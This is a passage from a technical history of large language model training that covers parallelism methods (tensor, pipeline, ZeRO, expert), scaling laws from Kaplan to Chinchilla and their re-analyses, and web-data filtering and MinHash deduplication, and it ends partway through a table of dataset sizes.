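Y = f(XA), Z = YB

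Each chip takes some of the columns of A and the matching rows of B. In the following example, X is (1, 2), the rows of A are (3, −1) and (−1, 2), and the rows of B are (2, 1) and (1, 4). The function f replaces negative numbers with zero (Megatron-LM used a smoother version).

| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column of A | (3, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| X times the column | 3 − 2 = 1 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| After applying f | 1 | 3 |
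| Row of B | (2, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Contribution to Z | (2, 1) | (3, 12) |

One all-reduce adds the contributions and gives both chips Z = (5, 13), the same as on a single chip.

Splitting A by rows instead would need an extra exchange, because the chips would have to add up their results before applying f and again after multiplying by B. Chip 1 would compute (3, −1) and chip 2 would compute (−2, 4), which add up to the correct result, (1, 3). If each chip applied f before adding, they would get (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4).

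Attention, the other half of the layer, already consists of independent units called heads, so each chip computes some of them. Each layer then needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass for every micro-batch.

These exchanges are hard to overlap with computation, because the next multiplication needs their result. Shoeybi and colleagues therefore kept each copy of the model inside one server, where the GPUs exchanged data at 300 GB per second, compared with 100 GB per second between servers. They split an 8.3-billion-parameter model across 8 GPUs and used data parallelism to run 64 copies on 512 GPUs. The cluster sustained 15.1 petaFLOP (15.1 × 10^15 FLOP) per second. That was 76% of what 512 GPUs would have achieved if each had run as fast as a single GPU training a 1.2-billion-parameter model without communication.

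The larger models also scored higher on LAMBADA, a test of filling in missing words. Accuracy rose from 61.7% with 2.5 billion parameters to 66.5% with 8.3 billion.

Rajbhandari and colleagues found that tensor parallelism used GPUs inefficiently when it extended beyond one server. They divided a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers of 16 GPUs each, and every GPU ran at less than 5% of its peak speed. The single GPU in the Megatron-LM comparison had reached 30%.

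### ZeRO: dividing what the copies store

Ordinary data parallelism wastes memory because every worker stores a full copy of the parameters, gradients and optimiser states. ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues developed at Microsoft, divides these among the workers in three stages. The table gives their memory figures for a model of 7.5 billion parameters on N = 64 GPUs, excluding activations.

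| ZeRO stage | What the GPUs divide | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | Memory per GPU | Data sent, relative to ordinary data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 1 |
| 1 | Optimiser values, including the 32-bit parameters | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 1 |
| 2 | Gradients as well | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 1 |
| 3 | 16-bit parameters as well | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 1.5 |

The first two stages save memory without adding communication because they change only the second half of the all-reduce. Each GPU uses its finished gradient total to update its part of the parameters, then sends the other GPUs the updated parameters, which take up the same space as the gradient totals it would otherwise have sent.

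In stage 3, no GPU keeps all the parameters. The GPUs gather each layer's parameters just before using them in the forward pass, discard them afterwards, and gather them again for the backward pass. The two gathers and the summing of the gradients each require a transfer the size of the model, making three such transfers instead of two. Engineers often call this method fully sharded data parallelism.

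Unlike tensor parallelism, ZeRO divides only the storage. Each GPU computes whole layers on its own part of the batch, so the number of passages in the batch still limits the number of GPUs.

Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that stage 3 could fit a trillion parameters on 1,024 GPUs, using 16 GB of memory on each, but estimated that training on the hardware of 2019 could take more than a year. They tested only stages 1 and 2, combined with tensor parallelism inside each server. On 400 GPUs, this system trained models of 100 billion parameters at about 15 petaFLOP per second. With a 60-billion-parameter model on 64 to 400 GPUs, doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the speed. Each GPU had less to store, so it had room to process more text at once, which made the arithmetic more efficient.

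### Expert parallelism: sending tokens to different chips

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used this design for a translation model with 600 billion parameters on 2,048 TPU cores. It replaced the block of two matrices in every second layer with 2,048 experts, one per core. Each core also had a full copy of the other layers, which it used for ordinary data parallelism.

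A token passes through an expert layer in four steps:

1. A small network called the gate scores all the experts and chooses at most two for the token.
2. In an exchange called all-to-all, every core sends each of its tokens to the cores that hold the chosen experts.
3. The experts process the tokens they receive.
4. A second all-to-all returns the results, and the token's original core averages them using the gate's scores as weights.

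If most tokens chose the same few experts, the other cores would have to wait for the cores running those experts. Lepikhin and colleagues added a penalty to the loss to discourage this and also limited how many tokens an expert could accept. With N tokens in the batch and E experts, the limit is about 2N/E, or roughly 3,900 tokens per expert for a batch of 4 million. A token skips the expert layer if both its chosen experts are full.

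The model trained in four days and scored 44.3 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. An ordinary model with 2.3 billion parameters scored 36.9 after six weeks of training on the same number of cores. Increasing the parameters 16-fold, from 37 billion to 600 billion, raised the compute needed for training only 3.6-fold.

The benefit of adding experts shrank as their number grew. In a 12-layer version, going from 128 to 512 experts per layer raised the score by 3.3 points, but going from 512 to 2,048 raised it by only 1.3.

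### A trillion parameters on 3,072 GPUs

Narayanan and colleagues combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on servers with eight A100 GPUs each. They used tensor parallelism within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers until the model fitted in memory, then added data parallelism to use the remaining GPUs. In a test with a model of about 162 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, 8-way tensor parallelism with an 8-stage pipeline worked best. Poor combinations could halve the speed.

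For their largest model, with 1,008 billion parameters, they used the following layout:

8 GPUs per stage × 64 stages × 6 copies = 3,072 GPUs

Each copy occupied 512 GPUs, so each GPU held about 2 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, these took up 32 GB of the GPU's 80 GB, leaving room for activations. The batch contained 3,072 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 512 passages per copy. If each micro-batch was one passage, the formula gives an idle share of 11% for a simple 64-stage pipeline. The model had 128 layers, so each GPU held part of two layers. Treating those two layers as separate groups reduces the idle share to 6%.

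The GPUs ran at 52% of their peak speed, for a total of 502 petaFLOP per second. Both figures include the repeated forward pass used to recalculate activations. Excluding that work, utilisation was about 39%, slightly below the 41% to 43% that Meta later measured for Llama 3.

The repeated forward pass also appears in their formula for training time. It adds 2 FLOP per parameter and token to the usual 6, so the total is 8:

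training time ≈ 8TP / (nX)

T is the number of tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of GPUs, and X the speed of each GPU. Narayanan and colleagues applied the formula to a model of GPT-3's size, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on 1,024 GPUs. In tests, each GPU reached 140 teraFLOP (140 × 10^12 FLOP) per second.

8 × (300 × 10^9) × (175 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

1,024 × (140 × 10^12) = 1.43 × 10^17 FLOP per second

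Dividing the first by the second gives 2.93 million seconds, or 34 days. The same calculation gives 84 days for training the trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens with 3,072 GPUs. Both figures are projections from short tests and assume that nothing fails.

The combination also scaled better than ZeRO's third stage. With the batch fixed at 1,536 passages, the team measured the speed of each GPU while training the 175-billion-parameter model:

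| GPUs | ZeRO stage 3 | Combined layout |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 teraFLOP per second | 153 teraFLOP per second |
| 768 | 88 | 149 |
| 1,536 | 44 | 141 |

With 1,536 GPUs, each GPU under ZeRO processed only one passage at a time but still had to gather every parameter in the model to do so. Narayanan and colleagues noted that combining ZeRO with tensor parallelism might have narrowed the gap.

### 2026: five methods in one scheme

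*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) described five methods as settings of one scheme. Most of a language model's parameters belong to layers that multiply a table of activations, with one row per token, by a matrix of parameters. A cluster can divide the matrix, the rows or both among its chips. It can also store either one in smaller pieces, called shards, and gather them just before multiplying.

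| Method | Parameter matrix | Rows of activations | Gathered before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Whole on every chip | Different passages on each chip | Nothing |
| Context parallelism | Whole on every chip | Different parts of one passage on each chip | Nothing |
| Tensor parallelism | Divided | The same on every chip | Nothing |
| Tensor with sequence parallelism | Divided | In shards between multiplication blocks | Activations |
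| Fully sharded data parallelism (ZeRO stage 3) | In shards | Different passages on each chip | Parameters |

Context parallelism splits very long passages across chips, which also have to exchange data during attention. Pipeline and expert parallelism are not part of the scheme but can be combined with it.

The practical gain comes from timing, because chips can gather parameters while they are still working on something else. Parameters stay the same until the next update, whereas activations are not available until the previous calculation finishes. Earlier software typically gathered the parameters of a whole transformer layer together, so the layer's first multiplication had to wait for all of them. Nvidia's software schedules the gathering separately for each multiplication. Turning off its three scheduling measures made training 20% slower on a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro,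 a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, and 6% slower on a shortened Nvidia model.

The full Nvidia model has 2 trillion parameters and uses 130 billion of them per token. It trained on 12,288 GB300 chips at 13.0 exaFLOP (13.0 × 10^18 FLOP) per second, not counting the work of recalculating activations. Measured the same way, this is about 35 times the speed of the trillion-parameter test in 2021, with four times as many chips. Each chip was 98% as fast as in a cluster of 4,096 chips.

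But the batch grew with the cluster, because each chip received one passage of 8,192 tokens. With 12,288 chips, a batch contained about 100 million tokens, nearly three times the estimated critical batch size for a run as long as Llama 3's. A real run of that length would probably waste much of the extra computation. When Fan and colleagues kept the batch at 12,288 passages and doubled the number of chips from 6,144 to 12,288, each chip ran 8% slower.

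They also compared their method with a carefully tuned pipeline on the shortened DeepSeek model. Their method was 27% to 31% faster on 256 to 1,024 chips but used 29% to 48% more memory. The pipeline's main problem was unequal stages. The last stage did 20% more computing than average, and the first spent 29% of its time on transfers and waiting. With perfectly balanced stages, the idle share would have been 4.5%. Larger batches helped the pipeline, and the gap narrowed from 26% to 16% when the batch grew eightfold.

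In 2021, sharding the parameters was much slower than a pipeline at large scale. Changes in hardware probably explain much of the reversal. Fast links joined 72 GPUs in the 2026 system, up from 8 in each 2021 server. Each 2026 chip also had nearly four times as much memory, so it could process more text each time it gathered the parameters. Fan and colleagues still recommend adding a pipeline when the batch is large and the stages are well balanced, or when there is too little computation to overlap with the gathering.

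### Which chips have to be neighbours

The 2021 layout for a trillion-parameter model shows how much the methods differ in traffic. One update took about 101 seconds, according to the formulas of Narayanan and colleagues. The table gives estimates of how much data each GPU sent in that time and how long sending it would take over one of the links between servers, at 25 GB per second. The estimates assume 2 bytes per number and micro-batches of one passage.

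| Method | Sent by each GPU per update | Time over a link between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, 8 GPUs | 752 GB | 30 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism, 64 stages | 27 GB | 1.1 seconds |
| Data parallelism, 6 copies | 6.6 GB | 0.3 seconds |

The chips would spend almost all of the 30 seconds for tensor parallelism waiting, and recalculating activations would add to the wait. Tensor parallelism therefore belongs inside a server or another group of chips with fast links.

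Pipeline and data parallelism can work over slower links between chips. Data parallelism exchanges gradients only once per update and can do so during the backward pass. In a pipeline, each chip sends activations only to the next stage. The figure of 27 GB is low partly because the eight GPUs of a server hold identical outputs, so each sends only an eighth to the next server. Huang and colleagues found that going from 2 stages to 8 made a transformer train 3.3 times as fast on GPUs without fast links, compared with 3.5 times on well-connected TPUs.

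Expert parallelism works best with neighbouring chips, because the experts cannot start until their tokens arrive. It can still use larger groups than tensor parallelism. Each token goes to only a few experts, however many chips share them, while in tensor parallelism every chip processes all of its group's tokens. Fan and colleagues spread the experts over 64 chips and kept each group within one set of fast links.

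Chips can gather sharded parameters from further away if they start early enough. In Nvidia's layout, the parameters used by every token were sharded within a group of 64 chips, but each expert's parameters were sharded across eight such groups, and the chips began gathering them one expert layer in advance.

Context parallelism is harder to scale. To handle passages of a million tokens, Fan and colleagues had to divide each one among 128 chips in two groups. The chips then had to exchange data, and they did no computing during 99.8% of the time spent on those exchanges.

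## 2018 to 2022: Scaling laws and the case for larger training runs

By 2021 engineers could train a model with a trillion parameters, but they still needed a reason to expect the result to justify the cost. In 2018 the main reason had been a pattern in past successes. By 2022 developers could train a few hundred small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to plan a run about 200 times as large as those in the experiments.

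### Counting compute from 2012 to 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of 15 prominent AI systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. Where a publication gave enough detail, the team counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. The team aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is accurate enough to measure growth of more than 300,000-fold.

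The compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would have increased it only sevenfold. Typical training runs used 1 to 8 GPUs in 2012 to 2014, while large runs in 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100, each about five times as fast as the earlier ones. Data parallelism then brought diminishing returns, until larger batches, faster links and specialised chips raised the number of chips a run could use effectively. Some projects also trained many networks side by side. One search for better network designs used 800 GPUs for 28 days to train 12,800 candidates. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

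Later datasets showed slower growth in training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems and treats the largest models separately. It also cites Lyzhov (2021), who found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier.

| Analysis | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
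| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Lyzhov | 2018 to 2020 | More than 2 years | Less than 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | Late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

Sevilla and colleagues attribute the gap between their estimate of compute growth and OpenAI's to a jump in late 2015, when a few companies began to train models with about 100 times the usual compute. A trend line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero includes that jump and looks very steep, while one that starts at AlphaGo Zero looks almost flat. The researchers had only 16 of the largest models and were not confident that these formed a separate group. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is also well below OpenAI's figure.

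### The bitter lesson

A record of growing compute does not show that compute caused the progress. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over the long run it had. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially.
2. Most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed. If it were, building human knowledge into a system would be one of the few ways to improve it.
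3. In slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available.
4. Over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have ended up the most effective by a large margin.

Researchers should therefore prefer general methods that keep improving as computation grows. In his notes on the essay, the writer Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as the main examples.

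The main objection is that better methods can also drive progress by greatly reducing the computation needed. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the transformer surpassed a three-year-older network at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero one year later with an estimated 8 times less. Sutton could reply that the transformer and AlphaZero are both general methods, so they support his advice about what to build, but these gains still show that more computation explains only part of the progress.

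Sutton's first premise, that computation keeps getting cheaper, explains little of the growth in training compute after 2012. Falling prices alone would have produced roughly the sevenfold increase expected from Moore's law, and most of the rest came from higher spending and parallel training. A developer deciding whether to spend ten times as much on a training run needed to know how much better the model would be, which Sutton did not estimate.

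### Loss as a function of scale

Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models in January 2020. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. The training data was up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

They measured loss as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a probability of 10%, and a loss of 1.61 to 20%. When only one resource limited the model, the loss closely followed a power law:

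| Limiting resource | Fitted loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute in FLOP, C, divided in the best way | (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

Loss fell slowly as compute increased. Halving it would take about a million times as much compute, if the law held that far. But the trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of levelling off. The details of the network's design mattered much less. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. A developer could therefore expect a larger version of the same design to work better, and could estimate by how much.

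Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. Larger models learned more from each token, so the way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop early, at about 10% above the loss it would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this took 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute. The best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.73, and the number of tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text.

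Most of the extra text could go into larger batches, so the number of successive updates would grow by only about 7%. Nearly all the extra work could therefore be done in parallel, which was convenient for anyone with a large cluster. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data" and called for more research on model parallelism.

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their formulas could not all remain true as compute grew. In the compute law, loss falls as C^−0.05. But under their recommended split of compute between model size and data, the amount of text grows so slowly that the data law allows loss to fall only as about C^−0.03. The two predictions start to conflict at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but within months OpenAI trained a model with more than a third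 of that compute.

### GPT-3 as the test

For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Training the largest, GPT-3, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI followed the advice to favour size over data, training GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Brown and colleagues trained the GPT-3 models on Nvidia V100 GPUs in part of a cluster provided by Microsoft. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs, 285,000 processor cores and a 400-gigabit network connection for each GPU server. Microsoft did not mention GPT-3 in the announcement. If this was the cluster, the GPT-3 run may have used fewer than the roughly 10,000 GPUs that Narayanan and colleagues attribute to it, because it used only part of the cluster.

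GPT-3's loss was only slightly higher than the trend predicted, so the trend had now held for two more orders of magnitude of compute. The team also wanted to know whether a lower loss would make the model more useful. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples of each task. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and put a description of the task, or typically 10 to 100 solved examples, in the text it was given to continue.

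| Test | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Questions from web searches (Natural Questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| Choosing the best ending (HellaSwag) | 78.9% | 79.3% | 85.6% |

GPT-3's trivia result was especially striking because the earlier systems on the two question-answering tests had been trained on the task and could look up documents. On LAMBADA, doubling the size of earlier models had raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points, and some researchers had argued against relying on further scaling. GPT-3 raised the score by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. A filtering error had left some test material in its training data, but it scored almost the same on the LAMBADA passages that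 did not overlap with that data.

People could barely distinguish GPT-3's short news articles from real ones, guessing correctly 52% of the time. The model was still poor at judging whether two statements were consistent and could almost never spell a word backwards.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a group of researchers found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue with much larger models, which companies soon built. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had been.

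### Chinchilla: a smaller model with more text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that these models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

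In the first, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of different sizes with each. The loss at each budget was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models could not learn enough from their text and larger ones saw too little text.

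For the third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters and the third is the loss from having too little text. With C = 6ND fixed, making the sum of these two terms as small as possible gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

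If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the model and the text should grow at the same rate.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The estimates implied that Gopher should have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also beat Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection. Because Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, it took much less compute to run.

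Chinchilla also used a slightly better optimiser, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled, and it was the only test at that scale. But the improvement was large and appeared on most kinds of task, which is good evidence that the earlier models were trained on too little text.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. Partway through such a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there. This makes short runs look less effective than they are, so small budgets seem to favour smaller models trained for longer, and the best model size seems to rise more steeply with the budget than it really does.

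Two re-analyses in 2024 found other causes. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the difference to Kaplan and colleagues studying small models and leaving the embedding table out of their parameter counts. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table adds only 5%. Leaving out the table therefore makes small models look far smaller than they are, which exaggerates how fast the best size grows.

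In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the original result, then removed the disagreement by counting the computation in the last layer, shortening the warm-up for small models, and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size. Contrary to Hoffmann and colleagues, they found that gradually lowering the learning rate was not essential.

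A third re-analysis corrected Chinchilla itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the fitted formula described it poorly. The range of uncertainty that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported for its exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. It would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit was

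L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

This agrees with the first two methods, so the correction strengthened the main conclusion. It also shows what was wrong with Gopher:

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

### Dividing 10^24 FLOP

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives

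10^24 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(10^24 / 120) ≈ 91 billion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 1.8 trillion tokens

The corrected formula gives nearly the same answer, 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' fit gives about 1.2 trillion parameters and leaves enough compute for only 140 billion tokens.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the smaller model needs at least 19 chips with 80 GB of memory each to hold one copy, and the larger one needs about 240. But the smaller model has to train on 13 times as much text. According to the critical-batch formula fitted by Zhang and colleagues, its batches can be about 3.4 times as large, so it still needs about four times as many sequential updates. Chinchilla's recipe therefore reduced the need for model parallelism and increased the need for data parallelism and text.

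### What the laws do not predict

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but a particular ability can change much more abruptly than the loss. GPT-3 solved almost all two-digit addition and subtraction problems, while the 13-billion-parameter model in the same series solved about half. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 80% and the smaller model less than 10%. The parameter law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts that the larger model's loss would be only about 18% lower.

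Part of the jump may come from the scoring, because an answer counted only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit right independently half the time, it gets a three-digit answer right 12.5% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it gets the whole answer right 73% of the time. A gradual improvement can therefore look sudden, but a developer who knows only the expected loss still cannot predict when a useful ability will appear.

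The corrected formula predicts losses only 1.3% apart for Chinchilla and Gopher, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. But it did worse than Gopher in four of the benchmark's 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

The scaling laws also lack a firm theoretical basis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local fits, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest compute budgets, so their estimates of the best size for very large runs may be too high. They also never reused text in training, so their formula does not cover developers who run out of new text.

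### Training for longer than the optimum

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed training budget. Running the model takes about 2 more FLOP per parameter for every token processed, so a company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 0.6 times the best size can reach the same loss with 20% more training compute. Applied to the example above, this means replacing the 91-billion-parameter model with one of 55 billion, at an extra cost of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Each token then takes about 7.3 × 10^10 fewer FLOP to process:

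(2 × 10^23) / (7.3 × 10^10) ≈ 2.7 trillion tokens

Once users have run more than 2.7 trillion tokens through the model, the smaller version is cheaper overall. That smaller version would have trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, or about 67 per parameter.

Meta went much further with the smallest Llama 3 model, training 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 39 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A larger model trained on fewer tokens could have reached a lower loss with the same compute, but models this small are cheap to run and fit on a single chip.

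## 2019 to 2026: Collecting, storing and delivering training data

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 50 times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Most of the text in datasets this large comes from the web, and much of what crawlers collect is menus, advertising and copies of other pages. Developers have to filter this out, then store the remaining text so that thousands of chips can each read a different part at once.

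### From web page to training text

Training datasets usually start from Common Crawl, an organisation that has published snapshots of the public web since 2007. Companies rarely disclose how they process these snapshots, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents every step for FineWeb, an open dataset built from 96 snapshots by Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. To choose between processing methods, the team trained small models on different versions of the data and compared their average scores on eight tests.

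Each web page goes through five steps:

1. A program extracts the main text from the page's code. Common Crawl also offers ready-made text, but it contains too many menus, and models trained on it did worse.
2. Basic filters drop adult sites, pages that do not seem to be in English, and pages with a lot of repetition or other signs of poor quality. This left 36 trillion tokens.
3. A search for near-duplicates removes pages that closely resemble others in the same snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens.
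4. Stricter quality rules reduced the total to 15 trillion tokens.
5. A final program replaces email and public IP addresses.

The rules in step 4 are crude, and their exact form matters. Google researchers built the C4 dataset from a single snapshot in 2019, dropping every line that did not end in punctuation. This improved test scores but removed about 30% of all tokens. Penedo and colleagues instead dropped pages where no more than 12% of lines ended in punctuation. Together with rules against repeated lines and very short lines, this removed 22% of tokens, and models trained on the remaining text did better than models trained on C4.

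Filtering rules written for ordinary prose can discard good technical writing. Reflection AI, which released its Beam model in November 2026, tried a standard set of these rules on the mathematics, code and science pages in its final corpus. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of that text, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection therefore sorted pages by subject and then filtered each subject separately.

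Developers now also use language models to judge the quality of training text. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 score 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the scores. Running the smaller model over all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100-hours. The best-rated pages contained only 1.3 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of them scored 37% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 33% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb.

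Reflection combined all these methods. It started with 245 billion pages and had 97 billion after removing exact copies. The pages in English or on technical subjects contained 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced this to 52.7 trillion. Filtering with rules then left 19.5 trillion, and filtering with trained classifiers left 9.7 trillion, or 9% of the 111 trillion.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

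Reflection's 97 billion pages form 4.7 × 10^21 possible pairs, too many to compare directly. MinHash instead gives each page a short signature, so that similar pages probably have similar signatures.

Take two short texts, "the museum opens at nine every day" and "the museum opens at ten every day". Cutting each into overlapping pairs of words gives six pairs per text. Four of the eight distinct pairs occur in both, so the similarity is 4/8, or 50%. A hash function then assigns a fixed but random-looking number to every pair:

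| Pair of words | Found in | Hash function 1 | Hash function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the museum | Both | 52 | 61 |
| museum opens | Both | 13 | 80 |
| opens at | Both | 74 | 39 |
| every day | Both | 38 | 47 |
| at nine | "Nine" text | 66 | 22 |
| nine every | "Nine" text | 45 | 58 |
| at ten | "Ten" text | 83 | 71 |
| ten every | "Ten" text | 27 | 94 |

For each function, the signature keeps only the smallest number in each text. The texts match on function 1, where both minimums are 13, but not on function 2, where the minimums are 22 and 39. Each of the eight pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the texts match only if that pair occurs in both, so the chance of a match equals the similarity, 50%.

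Penedo and colleagues cut pages into runs of five words and used 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 groups of 8. They treated two pages as duplicates if all 8 minimums matched in at least one group. For pages with similarity s, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

| Similarity | Chance of counting as duplicates |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | More than 99.9% |

A computer can sort pages by their values in each group and find the matches without comparing every pair.

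Removing more duplicates did not always improve models. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them scored little better than models trained without any de-duplication. They had started with the newest snapshot, so a page in an old snapshot survived only if no similar page appeared later. In one snapshot from 2013, the surviving 10% was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertising and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online longer and so recur in later snapshots. De-duplicating each snapshot separately kept those repeats and produced better models.

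Reflection removed duplicates throughout, kept the best 45% of its English web text, and deliberately repeated the highest-rated pages about twice. In tests on smaller models, using the better pages more often achieved the same loss with roughly 10% less compute than using all the retained pages equally often.

### From billions to tens of trillions of tokens

Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) puts OpenWebText, an open counterpart to the data behind GPT-2, at about 9 billion tokens. The table's figures for more recent models come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (Alibaba's Qwen3), Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (Z.ai's GLM-5) and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* (DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

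| Dataset or training run | Year | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 2019 | 0.009 |
| C4 | 2019 | 0.17 |
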